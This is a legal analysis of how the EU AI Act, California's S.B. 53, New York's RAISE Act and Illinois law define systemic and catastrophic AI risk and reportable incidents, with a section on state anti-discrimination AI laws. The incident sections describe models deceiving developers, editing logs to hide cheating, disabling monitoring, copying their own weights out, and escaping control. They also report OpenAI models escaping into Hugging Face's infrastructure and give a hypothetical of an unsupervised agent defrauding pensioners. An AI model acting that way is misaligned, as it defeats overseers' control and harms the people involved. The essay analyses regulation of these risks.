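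The threshold matters only for general-purpose models. As a rough test, the European Commission counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Models that do only a narrow set of tasks, such as playing chess or predicting the weather, don't count as general-purpose, however much computation their training used. A specialised model for designing viruses presumably wouldn't count either, even if it were more dangerous than any chatbot.

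#### Notification and rebuttal

A provider has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. Companies plan their computing budgets in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main training run starts. The notification can therefore arrive months before the model is finished.

The provider can argue in its notification that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. It has the burden of proof, and will usually try to show that the model isn't among the most advanced, using actual or forecast test results. It can't rely on its safeguards. A model that contains the information needed to make a nerve agent but has been trained not to reveal it still poses the risk, in the Commission's view. Safeguards are part of what the Act requires the provider to do about that risk.

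The provider's duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. If the Commission accepts it, the model is no longer classified as having systemic risk, but the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

Hacker and colleagues argue that high-impact capabilities shouldn't be enough by themselves to classify a model as having systemic risk, and that the model should also have to pose a systemic risk as Article 3(65) defines it. The wording of Article 51 doesn't support this, since it mentions only capabilities. The right to rebut gives their argument some support, because it depends on whether the model presents "systemic risks". The Commission's guidelines accept that a highly capable model may pose no systemic risk, though they treat this as unusual.

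#### Designation

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that such a model may pose systemic risks through its reach, its scalability or its scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks.

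Annex XIII of the AI Act lists what the Commission must consider when deciding whether to designate a general-purpose AI model as having systemic risk. The list starts with the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data set and the amount of computation (Mishcon de Reya, *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk*). It also includes test results, autonomy and the number of users. According to Hacker and colleagues, the Act presumes sufficient reach once at least 10,000 registered businesses in the EU have access to the model. A provider that disagrees with its designation must wait six months before asking for a reassessment and must give new reasons.

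#### An ageing threshold

Carey puts the number of models above the 10^25 threshold at around twenty-five in 2025. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the independent experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter cite estimates that hundreds of models will exceed the threshold within a few years. They say they wrote the chapter for only 5 to 15 providers. They asked the Commission to update the threshold and to consider measures other than computation.

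Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to keep up with the state of the art, and it can do so without reopening the Act. According to Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025), France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to spare their own companies. The Commission's priorities for 2026 included a review of the threshold but not work on the criteria for systemic risk, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). By April 2026 the Commission still hadn't committed to a change, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026). The Act's text of 27 July 2026 still sets the threshold at 10^25.

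Providers of new models have had to comply with these rules since 2 August 2025, and providers of models on the market before that date have until 2 August 2027, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

### How the Code of Practice turns the definition into a list

The Act requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks, but its articles don't list them. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) lists four risks that all signatories must assess. They must also search for others.

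| Risk | Central wording in Appendix 1.4 | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | "enabling" such "attacks or accidents" | "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors", or significantly increasing the impact they could achieve, at any stage from designing a weapon to using it |
| Loss of control | "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" | Possible causes such as misalignment with human intent or values, deception, self-replication, resistance to changes in its goals, and power-seeking |
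| Cyber offence | "enabling large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks", including on critical infrastructure | Lower barriers or greater impact, for example through automated discovery of software vulnerabilities |
| Harmful manipulation | "enabling the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" | Persuasion, deception or personalised targeting aimed at "large populations or high-stakes decision-makers" |

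None of the four risks has a minimum number of deaths or amount of damage, unlike "catastrophic risk" in the American state laws. The definitions for weapons and cyberattacks rely on the word "significantly" instead. A model that gets a chemistry student through the steps where amateurs usually fail probably lowers the barriers to an attack significantly, while one that saves an experienced virologist a few hours of library research probably doesn't.

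Loss of control doesn't require a victim, because the danger is that people can no longer correct or stop the model. Whether manipulation is covered depends on whom it targets. The definition covers a model manipulating voters in ten million private conversations before an election, but not the same model helping a fraudster court one pensioner, however much money the pensioner loses.

Signatories decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, but they have to define measurable risk levels in advance. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, considers it important to set these levels early because doing so stops a company from relaxing its standards just before a launch.

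#### The search for other risks

Appendix 1.1 repeats the Act's five headings: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It lists many examples under these headings for signatories to draw on, including major accidents, public mental health, freedom of expression, non-discrimination, privacy, the environment, the welfare of animals and other non-humans, economic security, democratic processes and the concentration of power. The list also includes illegal, violent, hateful or false content, such as sexual images of children.

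The company then checks each candidate risk against the criteria in Article 3(65), which are its link to high-impact capabilities, its effect on the market and its spread along the value chain. It also considers whether the harm would be fast, hard to reverse or likely to set off other harms, and looks for its sources. Samwald and colleagues list 37 possible sources. Of these, 14 are capabilities, such as evading human oversight, 10 are "propensities", such as discriminatory bias, and 13 concern the model's circumstances, such as its access to tools or its number of users.

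Suppose a company's chatbot might make some users dangerously dependent on it. Public mental health is on the list, so the company has to consider this risk. It might conclude that the risk isn't specific to advanced capabilities, because less capable companion apps did the same thing years ago. Or it might conclude that a more persuasive model with a long memory makes the problem much worse. Both conclusions seem arguable, and the company itself makes the initial decision.

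### What happened to discrimination

Recital 110 of the Act gives harmful discrimination or disinformation at scale as examples of systemic risk. Recitals aren't binding, but they help courts interpret the articles. The European Commission repeated both examples in 2024, alongside biological weapons and loss of control.

The drafters of the Code at first counted discrimination as a systemic risk. The draft taxonomy that Karathanasis examined named it alongside cyber offence and loss of control, and the feedback form in Communia's *First Draft General Purpose AI Code of Practice Survey* (2024) has a separate section for a "Taxonomy of systemic risks". A later draft split the risks into two lists. According to Carey, signatories had to consider the "selected systemic risks", while risks to fundamental rights moved to a list of "other types of risk for potential consideration".

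The drafters also reduced the number of commitments for providers of models with systemic risk, from 16 in the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) to ten in the final chapter.

The final version gives rights slightly more weight than the split lists did. Signatories must now consider non-discrimination and privacy when they compile their list of possible risks, but they don't have to conclude that risks to either are systemic. The entry on manipulation also mentions fundamental rights and "exploitation based on protected characteristics". That could cover a campaign that feeds false voting information to a religious minority, but not a model that ranks job applicants from that minority lower.

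#### Why it moved

Hacker and colleagues describe considerable tension in the working groups between participants who wanted to concentrate on extreme risks to society and those who gave equal weight to harms people already suffer. The big American developers and the campaigners on existential risk, who often disagree, both preferred to concentrate on extreme risks.

There was also a legal argument, which Hacker and colleagues accept as valid. Simple machine-learning systems have discriminated since the 2010s, so discrimination is hardly "specific" to the capabilities of the most advanced models. The chairs of the Code called specificity the core of the definition in their statement, and they asked the Commission to make clear that the duties cover only risks specific to these models.

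Carey's explanation is instead that providers have the expertise, so the risks that remain will be the ones they can quantify and model technically. This doesn't fit the result very well. Loss of control stayed on the list, even though it is much harder to quantify than a model's preference for men over women, which anyone with enough test applications can measure. The argument from specificity explains the change better.

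That argument isn't conclusive either. If weapons count because advanced models make an old danger worse, discrimination could count for the same reason. The evidence that Hacker and colleagues review is mixed. Larger models can show less open bias after certain kinds of training, but implicit bias seems to increase with size in the Llama and GPT families. Hacker and colleagues conclude that large-scale discrimination does qualify as a systemic risk, partly because companies use the most advanced models so widely. That reason is weaker, since Article 3(65) ties the risk to capabilities, and an equally popular but less capable model would spread bias just as far.

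It is easier to argue that bias meets the market condition. If biased models keep qualified people out of jobs and credit, companies hire worse candidates and fewer businesses start.

They expect the Commission, in practice, to leave discrimination to the rules on high-risk systems and to focus its supervision of models on the four listed risks. Until those rules apply to recruitment and credit in December 2027, a biased frontier model falls mostly under equality and data protection law, unless its provider decides that the bias is a systemic risk.

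### Too vague, too narrow or usefully open

Carey's main objection is that the Act "institutionalises" uncertainty. Nobody knew what these models would do, so the legislators used a term, "systemic risk", that postpones the question and makes the uncertainty a permanent part of the law. The computing threshold looks precise, but it is based on older models and doesn't specify which harms matter. The companies that create the risks help to complete the definition. Karathanasis worries about how the same gap affects enforcement, because a provider could admit that a risk is serious and still argue that it isn't "systemic".

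Carey also sees a gap between the rules for models and the rules for the systems that companies build from them. The model's provider has to deal with systemic risk, but a company that builds a product on the model mostly has only transparency duties unless the product is high-risk, even though the harm happens in the product. The Code partly addresses this, since signatories are supposed to consider the software and settings in which others can be expected to use the model. But a model's developer can foresee only so much about a product that someone else hasn't designed yet.

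Khutsishvili (2025), in *A False Confidence in the EU AI Act*, argues nearly the opposite, that the Act treats "general-purpose AI" and "systemic risk" as settled categories when researchers still dispute them, and that Europe may be stuck with an outdated framework. She and Carey can both be partly right, because the Act's threshold is rigid while its list of possible harms is loose.

The best argument for an open definition is the Act's history. The Commission first proposed the Act almost two years before ChatGPT's release, which, as Carey recounts, forced negotiators to add rules for a kind of model they hadn't planned for. A closed list of harms from that time would probably have become just as outdated. Carey also describes an EU rule on the mesh of fishing nets, meant to let small fish escape. Scientists later questioned it because removing the large fish left a stock less likely to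 produce large fish. Carey uses this example to show how unreliable the science behind a law can be. That unreliability is also a good reason not to write today's best guess about AI into a statute.

The definition is open, but people still have to update its fixed parts. The chairs recommended reviewing the safety chapter regularly, for example every two years, with emergency changes in rare cases. Such updates would help keep the list of risks current but couldn't remove the words "specific to the high-impact capabilities" from the Act.

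Hacker and colleagues would remove them. They propose separating what counts as a systemic risk from which companies must address it, two questions that Article 3(65) combines. The EU could then limit the duties to the largest models, to spare small firms, without implying that smaller or older models can't cause systemic harm. This would require amending the Act, but the legislators left Articles 3(64) and 3(65) unchanged when they amended it in 2026.

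## The definition of catastrophic risk in California, New York and Illinois

California, New York and Illinois regulate the most advanced AI models, but their laws concern only disasters that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage to property. All three call this "catastrophic risk" and define it in the same words. The EU also regulates the most advanced models, but its definition of systemic risk has no minimum number of victims.

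The wording of the definition comes from California's S.B. 53, which Governor Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, a year after he vetoed S.B. 1047. S.B. 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois became the third state with such a law on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed it (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Illinois will require large developers to register from January 2027 and to publish safety frameworks from January 2028.

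These laws mainly require companies to explain how they handle catastrophic risk, not to mislead anyone about it, and to report critical safety incidents. None of them forbids releasing a dangerous model. The definitions therefore determine what a company has to write about and when it has to contact the authorities.

### The models and developers covered

California's S.B. 53, as reproduced in AGORA's online archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), first defines a "foundation model" as a model with broad training data, general outputs and many possible uses. It then defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold.

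A model that only just passes the EU's threshold therefore falls far short of California's. A model with 1 trillion parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens, needs about 6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 operations, which is above both thresholds. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total, so a model that isn't a frontier model after its first training run can become one later. A specialised model for designing viruses isn't a foundation model, so it falls outside both the state laws and the EU's rules.

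A frontier developer is a person or company that has trained or started to train a frontier model. It counts as "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Only large frontier developers have to write a safety framework, but every frontier developer has to publish a short report on each new model and report critical safety incidents. A start-up that spends $2 billion on training but has only $100 million in revenue therefore has to report incidents but doesn't need a framework. Companies that only build products on someone else's model aren't frontier developers, as DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) points out.

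California's legislators accepted in their findings that smaller companies' models might one day pose significant catastrophic risk. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer, which determine which companies the law covers. The department doesn't have to do the same for "catastrophic risk", so California has no regular way to reconsider which disasters the law covers.

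### The parts of the definition

Under S.B. 53, a catastrophic risk must be "foreseeable and material". A frontier developer's work with a frontier model must materially contribute to the harm, and the harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of these things:

- gives expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"
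- evades the control of its developer or user

The act doesn't define "foreseeable" or "material", or give a probability for either. A 1 in 1,000 chance of a pandemic would seem material to most people, but a company could disagree without contradicting the text. Large developers also set their own thresholds for deciding when a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk.

The developer doesn't have to be the main cause of the harm. If terrorists make most of a nerve agent themselves and a model explains the one step they kept getting wrong, the model probably contributes materially to the harm. The definition covers developing, storing, using and deploying a model, so it includes dangers from a model that the developer hasn't released.

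The casualty threshold is *more than* 50 people, so 50 deaths aren't enough. Summaries are often imprecise about this. For example, the Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) gives the figures as "50+" and "at least $1 billion". Deaths and serious injuries are added together, so 20 deaths and 31 serious injuries would meet the threshold. Property damage is counted separately, so an attack that kills 40 people and does $900 million of damage meets neither threshold.

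Property can be tangible or intangible, but a fall in share value doesn't count as a loss of property. If a model destroys a bank's records and the bank's market value drops by $20 billion, only the loss of the records and other property counts.

The list of crimes excludes many accidents, because murder normally requires an intention to kill or something close to it, and the list leaves out manslaughter. If a frontier model running a chemical plant misread a sensor and the resulting gas leak killed 200 people, the deaths would probably fall outside the definition. The model would not have done anything like murder or assault, helped anyone make a weapon, or evaded control. Yet California's legislators named "malfunctions" in their findings as a source of catastrophic risk.

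#### The exclusions

The definition excludes risks from information that anyone can find in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. This exclusion covers a model that repeats a recipe from a chemistry textbook, but probably not one that works out from photographs why a synthesis failed, because no textbook contains that advice. A company also can't invoke the exclusion by showing that a rival's chatbot would have given the same answer.

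The definition also excludes lawful activity of the federal government. This exclusion covers military and intelligence work, but not the work of a state police force or a foreign army.

The remaining exclusion covers harm that a model causes in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. It adds little because the definition already requires a material contribution, but it may reassure a company if, for example, its model only wrote emails for a business and the business's other software caused the harm.

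### A cyberattack with a human in charge

A criminal uses a frontier model to break into the computers of 40 hospitals. The model finds the weaknesses and writes the code, while the criminal chooses the hospitals, reads the results and approves each step. The computers fail and 60 patients die.

The attack appears to fall outside the definition, even though it caused enough deaths to qualify and the model clearly made a material contribution. A cyberattack counts only if there is no meaningful human oversight, and the criminal oversaw everything. The attack involved no chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The model also did not evade its user's control, since it did what the user wanted. One could argue that it evaded the *developer's* control, because the developer had presumably forbidden this use, but "evading" suggests that the model acted on its own, not that a user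 tricked it.

The definition would cover the case if the same criminal had used the model for expert help with a nerve agent, because for weapons the model only has to assist. It is unclear why assistance with hacking should be treated differently.

A prosecutor could argue for a broader reading. The legislators listed AI-enabled hacking among the catastrophic risks that concerned them, and S.B. 53 requires courts to interpret it liberally. A judge might decide that a criminal's supervision isn't "meaningful" because it protects nobody. But the drafting history supports the narrow reading. In July 2025 the bill covered a model's capacity to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack", according to *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing that month. The legislators then removed "assist" and applied the human-oversight condition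 to cyberattacks. Courts usually treat such changes as deliberate, so the narrow reading seems more likely.

The EU's Code of Practice has no such problem, since it covers models "enabling" large cyberattacks, whoever is in charge.

Many real attacks will fall somewhere in between. A person who types one instruction and leaves the model to run probably isn't supervising the attack in a meaningful way, but might be if they make five decisions while the model makes five hundred. The act has no test for deciding such cases.

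The gap matters less for safety frameworks than for incident reports. Before a release, a company has to assess what its model could do without supervision, so a model that could attack 40 hospitals by itself poses a catastrophic risk even if most criminals would prefer to supervise it. Incident reports depend on what actually happened, so if a criminal was involved in the attack, the company may not have to report it.

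### A fraud made up of many thefts

The limit to a "single incident" causes a different problem. For example, the owner of an AI agent running on a frontier model might tell it to make money and then stop paying attention. The agent might then phone pensioners, pretending to be their bank, and over eight months take $2,000 from each of 600,000 people, or $1.2 billion in total.

This is theft by false pretence, no human supervises it, and the money is property. The thefts total more than $1 billion, but no single theft comes close to that amount. Whether they meet the definition of catastrophic risk therefore depends on whether the 600,000 phone calls count as one incident.

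The July 2025 draft would clearly have covered this eight-month fraud, because it referred to a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", and such a fraud is an ordinary example of a scheme. Legislators later cut the phrase to "single incident", which is strong evidence that they no longer meant to include frauds like this one.

The state could reply that the incident was one agent running on one instruction, and that the thefts were only its effects. This would be more convincing if the agent had used one flaw in a payment system to empty all the accounts in a night, because the thefts would then have a common cause and happen at almost the same time. Here the thefts took eight months of separate conversations, each with its own lie, so the company has the better argument.

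New York's Department of Financial Services may be able to clarify what "incident" means without a new statute. According to DWT, the department has broad power to make rules under the state's law. A rule that brought back "course of conduct" would probably be challenged in court.

### Critical safety incidents

S.B. 53 defines catastrophic risk in terms of what might happen. A "critical safety incident" is something that has happened, and a developer must report it. There are four kinds:

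- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or copies them out, and a person dies or suffers bodily injury as a result
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", except in a test designed to provoke such behaviour

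The amount of harm required varies widely. For loss of control, one bodily injury is enough, even a minor one. If a frontier model steering a warehouse robot ignores a stop command and breaks a worker's finger, the developer probably has to report it. If the model instead ignores the command and destroys $500 million worth of a customer's data, the developer probably has nothing to report, because nobody was hurt and the loss is below $1 billion.

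In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped into Hugging Face's infrastructure, a fairly clear example of models acting outside their developer's control. In California, that loss of control alone wouldn't make the escape a critical safety incident unless it injured somebody.

The act doesn't define "loss of control" either. A company that publishes its model's weights can no longer switch off other people's copies. The wording doesn't clearly rule out treating every later injury involving a copy as a loss-of-control incident, though that would be a strange reading.

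It is also unclear how much harm must follow when a catastrophic risk materialises. Suppose a group uses a model's expert help to release a pathogen that could have killed thousands, but the police act quickly and only 12 people die. On a strict reading, a catastrophic risk is a risk of more than 50 casualties, so it materialises only when there are that many. On a looser reading, the dangerous event took place and harm resulted, so the developer must report it. The looser reading fits the wording better, since the text requires "harm" without repeating the figures. It also suits a reporting system better, since the authorities should learn of an attack like this before the next one.

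Deception is the only kind of critical safety incident that requires no harm. A model that edits a log file to hide that it cheated on a programming task has deceived its developer, but it might not have increased the risk of a catastrophe by much. Disabling its monitoring and then starting to copy its own weights to an outside server would probably increase that risk much more. The exception for tests applies only if the test was meant to provoke deception, so a model that unexpectedly lies during a test of its chemistry knowledge can still cause a critical safety incident.

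California's whistleblower protections use slightly different definitions. These cover a frontier developer's foundation models of any size and include theft of model weights that leads only to property damage.

### How the definition became narrower

Senator Scott Wiener wrote both S.B. 1047 and S.B. 53. The central term in S.B. 1047 was "critical harm", which meant mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, mainly from weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or crimes by a model with little human oversight. The term also covered other grave harms of comparable severity. The bill would have required developers to be able to shut their models down, and would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

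In his veto message, Newsom agreed that California needed safety protocols but objected to a solution that wasn't "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis". He then convened a group of experts, who published their report in June 2025. Wiener presented S.B. 53 as a way to carry out the group's recommendations, mainly through publicity rather than prohibition.

The definitions changed a great deal between July and September 2025.

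| Part | July 2025 draft | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| People killed or seriously injured | More than 100 | More than 50 |
| Damage | More than $1 billion in damage to "rights in money or property" | More than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it, ignoring share values |
| Period | One incident, scheme or course of conduct | One incident |
| Cyberattack | The model conducts it or assists | The model carries it out without meaningful human oversight |
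| Other crimes | Extortion, theft, or any serious or violent felony, with limited human intervention | Murder, assault, extortion or theft, without meaningful human oversight |
| Weight theft | Always an incident | Only if someone dies or is injured |
| Loss of control | Death, injury or financial damage | Death or injury |
| Deception of the developer | An incident outside tests designed to provoke it | Also requires materially increased catastrophic risk |

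Nearly every change narrowed the definitions. The exception is the casualty threshold, which fell by half, so the final version covers a disaster with 60 victims that the draft would not have covered. That expansion seems small compared with the removal of assisted cyberattacks and long-running schemes, either of which could affect far more people.

The legislators made these changes mostly to reduce opposition. In a second analysis, published in September and also titled *SB 53*, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that the bill had become narrower "to address opposition concerns". The changes it listed included raising the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, adding the new exclusions, and limiting some incidents to those that "actually result in harm". The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress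 still opposed the bill, while the AI company Anthropic supported it.

Requiring actual harm has the obvious drawback of excluding near misses, from which regulators of aircraft and medicines learn a lot. A model that escapes its developer's control without hurting anyone is a near miss of the kind S.B. 53 is meant to prevent. The opponents could reply that "loss of control" is too vague to report without some visible result, since software does unexpected things every day. A threshold between a harmless bug and an injured person would have met that objection, and the legislators did set one for deception.

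#### New York

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) originally had its own definition. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 used the term "critical harm", meaning the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in monetary or property damage, "caused or materially enabled" by the developer's model, according to DLA Piper (2025).

New York's bill was stricter than California's law about causes. According to Gluck's *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*, the harm had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, and the activities a "substantial factor" in it. Under an earlier New York State Senate print of the bill, if a human attacker did the harm, the developer's activities counted as a cause only if they had made it "substantially easier or more likely" for the attacker to do so. That test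 might have handled the hospital example better than California's condition about oversight, because it depends on how much the model helped rather than on who was overseeing it.

The earlier RAISE Act defined incidents more broadly. According to the National Law Review, it covered the theft or escape of model weights, critical failures of technical controls and unauthorised use of a model.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version on 19 December 2025, but complained in a memorandum that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". She had already agreed on amendments with the legislature, and signed them on 27 March 2026. The amendments replaced the new article with one built on California's definitions. This lowered the casualty threshold from 100 to more than 50 and loosened the causal test, but excluded most incidents in which nobody is hurt.

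### The three enacted texts compared

S.B. 53, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* define catastrophic risk identically, apart from numbering, punctuation and whether the amounts appear as words or figures. The same is true of the four kinds of critical safety incident. The three texts differ in the surrounding terms.

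| Term | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained a frontier model or started to, and has used or intends to use enough computing power | Same as California | Trains a frontier model or starts to, using enough computing power; no mention of intention |
| Access that isn't deployment | Mainly for developing or evaluating the model | Same as California | Also for researching it |
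| Government bodies as developers | "Person" not defined | Excluded by the definition of "person" | Excluded by the definition of "person" |
| Link to the state | None required | The model must be developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | Required only for the disclosure statement |
| Universities | No exemption | Academic research at accredited New York universities is exempt | No exemption |

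The Illinois definition doesn't mention intention, which could matter for a company in the middle of a training run. If the company has used 6 × 10^25 operations and plans to reach 2 × 10^26, it is already a frontier developer in California and New York. In Illinois, it has "initiated" the training of a model that isn't yet over the threshold, and it could argue that the law doesn't apply until the model crosses it. The argument isn't very strong, because the word "initiates" would then have almost no effect.

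Law firms disagree about whether New York's wording on loss of control differs from California's. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes the control-evasion part of New York's catastrophic risk definition as applying only when a model evades control "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* and Gluck both treat the two states' definitions as the same.

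Morrison Foerster and Gluck are right. In the New York statute, the words "materially increased catastrophic risk" appear only in the description of deception, as in California. The definition of catastrophic risk refers to a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", without those words. Wiley's version would also be circular, because a catastrophic risk would exist only where there was an increase in catastrophic risk.

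Gluck's chart also contains an error, listing "loss of property" among the harms that make loss of control reportable in California. The July draft included financial damage of this kind, but the enacted text doesn't. A company that relied on the chart would report more than it had to. Relying on Wiley might instead lead it to leave a real risk out of its framework.

Other states may well copy the same text. DWT's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes an emerging common state model, and Capitol News Illinois reported that Pritzker wanted Congress to pass similar legislation. The state bills in CSIS's comparison already use similar thresholds. Copying the text lets companies prepare one risk assessment for several states, but it also repeats the gaps in the definition. A California court's interpretation of "single incident" would probably influence the other states.

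### Disinformation, bias and the environment

The most common criticism of these definitions is that they ignore the harms people already suffer from AI. Much of the evidence for this comes from the California committee's own analyses, which list disinformation, bias, privacy violations and environmental damage among the risks of advanced models and note that several of these have already had real-world effects. The definition of catastrophic risk mainly covers loss of control and widespread harm by malicious actors, which the analyses describe as less established.

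Bias and disinformation fall outside the definition because they usually cause neither physical injury nor property damage, and even when they do, the model's conduct isn't on the list. If an unsupervised model flooded a city with false reports that a minority group had poisoned the water, and 60 people died in the resulting riots, there would be enough deaths to qualify. But spreading lies isn't a cyberattack or one of the four listed crimes, and the rioters did the killing. A model that unfairly rejects a million job applicants causes neither kind of harm and does nothing on the list.

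Environmental harm can count indirectly, as property damage. An example would be a model carrying out an unsupervised cyberattack on a dam, causing a flood that ruins $2 billion worth of farmland. Data centres' consumption of water and electricity does not count, because it does not result from an incident.

Wiener defended the narrow scope of S.B. 53 by emphasising that it covers only companies that spend hundreds of millions of dollars on the most advanced models, and that developers would report "carefully defined" incidents. California's legislators wanted to track serious risks at the frontier without burdening smaller companies. They also had a political reason to keep the law narrow, since Newsom had vetoed a stronger bill and might have vetoed another. In New York, Hochul wanted more specific duties. In Illinois, Senator Mary Edly-Allen, who sponsored the bill, wanted safeguards in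 place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs", according to the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen’s landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*.

These are reasonable grounds for leaving out bias. Discrimination isn't specific to frontier models, so a law that covers only a handful of very large developers would be a poor way to stop it. The case for leaving out disinformation is weaker, because more capable models may well be more persuasive. The EU's Code of Practice includes large-scale manipulation for this reason.

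But the sponsors' reasons don't explain why the law leaves out some frontier risks. A hacker using a frontier model to shut down 40 hospitals is a frontier risk by any ordinary meaning of the phrase, and so is a model whose mistake kills 200 people at a chemical plant. Covering both would mean restoring the word "assist" and adding a fourth item to the list, for fatal malfunctions. Neither change would bring in small companies or require anyone to measure bias.

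## Laws that name particular harms to individuals

Other laws and provisions each name one kind of harm, such as discrimination or a fake nude photograph, instead of relying on a general idea of safety or a minimum number of deaths. A single victim is usually enough for them to apply. They address cases such as a hiring program that rejects one woman because of her sex, or a chatbot that encourages one teenager to starve himself, which fall far below a threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

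When a law has no casualty threshold, legislators mostly limit its scope by specifying how the company must be linked to the harm. A law can require that the company intended the harm, that its system caused the harm, that someone designed the system in a certain way, or only that the system produced certain words or pictures. The same event can be illegal under one test and legal under another.

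### Discrimination

Colorado's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) defined "algorithmic discrimination" as "unlawful differential treatment or impact" that results from the use of an AI system and disfavours someone because of age, race, sex, disability or another protected characteristic. "Treatment" covers a program that scores women lower because they are women, while "impact" covers a rule that looks neutral but disadvantages women more than men.

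The word "unlawful" ties the definition to existing discrimination law, so not every statistical gap between groups counts. A fire service that tests whether applicants can carry a hose up a ladder will probably pass a smaller share of women than men, but the test may be lawful if the job requires it.

S.B. 24-205 required developers and deployers to use reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable algorithmic discrimination in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters. A developer that found its system had probably discriminated had to tell Colorado's attorney general within 90 days. Discrimination against one person was enough, whereas the European Commission reads part (c) of the EU's definition of "serious incident" as covering only large-scale infringements.

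The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (H.B. 149), in force since January 2026, forbids developing or deploying an AI system "with the intent to unlawfully discriminate" against a protected class. A disparate impact (a worse result for one group) isn't enough by itself to prove that intent. The law has no category of high-risk systems, as Moore & Van Allen's *A Red State Model for Comprehensive AI Laws* notes, so in principle this ban applies to any AI system. The law exempts insurers already covered by other discrimination rules, and it treats federally insured banks as compliant if they follow banking law.

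#### One hiring program under both tests

Suppose a warehouse company trains a program on the records of its past employees. The program learns that people with gaps in their work history tend to leave sooner, so it gives applicants with gaps lower scores. Nobody at the company has thought about women, but women have more gaps because more of them have stopped work to raise children. The program shortlists 300 of the 1,000 men who apply and 180 of the 1,000 women.

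The women's success rate is 18% and the men's is 30%, a ratio of 0.6. Under a rule of thumb in federal guidelines from 1978, a ratio below 0.8 suggests a discriminatory impact. The company could still defend the program by proving that gaps predict how long people stay and that it needs to select for this. If it can't, the impact is unlawful and the program meets Colorado's 2024 definition. In Texas, the company has not violated H.B. 149, because it didn't intend to discriminate.

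Suppose the owner of a second warehouse wants to hire fewer women and tells his programmer to lower their scores. The programmer makes a mistake, so the adjustment never runs, and the program shortlists 240 men and 240 women.

| Case | Colorado's 2024 definition (effect) | Texas's H.B. 149 (intent) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody intends to discriminate, but far fewer women make the shortlist | Met, unless the company can justify its criterion | Not met |
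| The owner intends to discriminate, but the program treats women equally | Not met, because no discrimination results | Met |

The definition would not cover what the owner's program did, though he might still have breached Colorado's duty of reasonable care, since he could foresee the risk.

The effects test suits machine learning better than an intent test, because a program has no motives and its developers often don't know which patterns it has picked up. Anyone with the figures can calculate the ratio of 0.6, while proving intent usually requires a written record, such as an email, that reveals the motive. The main objection is that a company can become liable for a pattern it didn't create, and might respond by raising women's scores, which is itself discrimination by sex. President Trump's December 2025 executive order on state AI laws made the related argument that Colorado's law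 might force models to give false results.

An intent test also gives companies a reason not to check whether their programs disadvantage a particular group, though even a company that checks may avoid liability. In a 1979 case about preference for veterans in government jobs, the US Supreme Court held that discriminatory intent means acting *because of* an effect on a group, not merely *in spite of* it. If Texas courts follow that reasoning, the first warehouse could learn about the 180 women, keep the program because it is cheap, and still not violate H.B. 149. The figures would be stronger evidence of intent if a manager had also written that the program would save on maternity leave.

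#### Colorado's replacement

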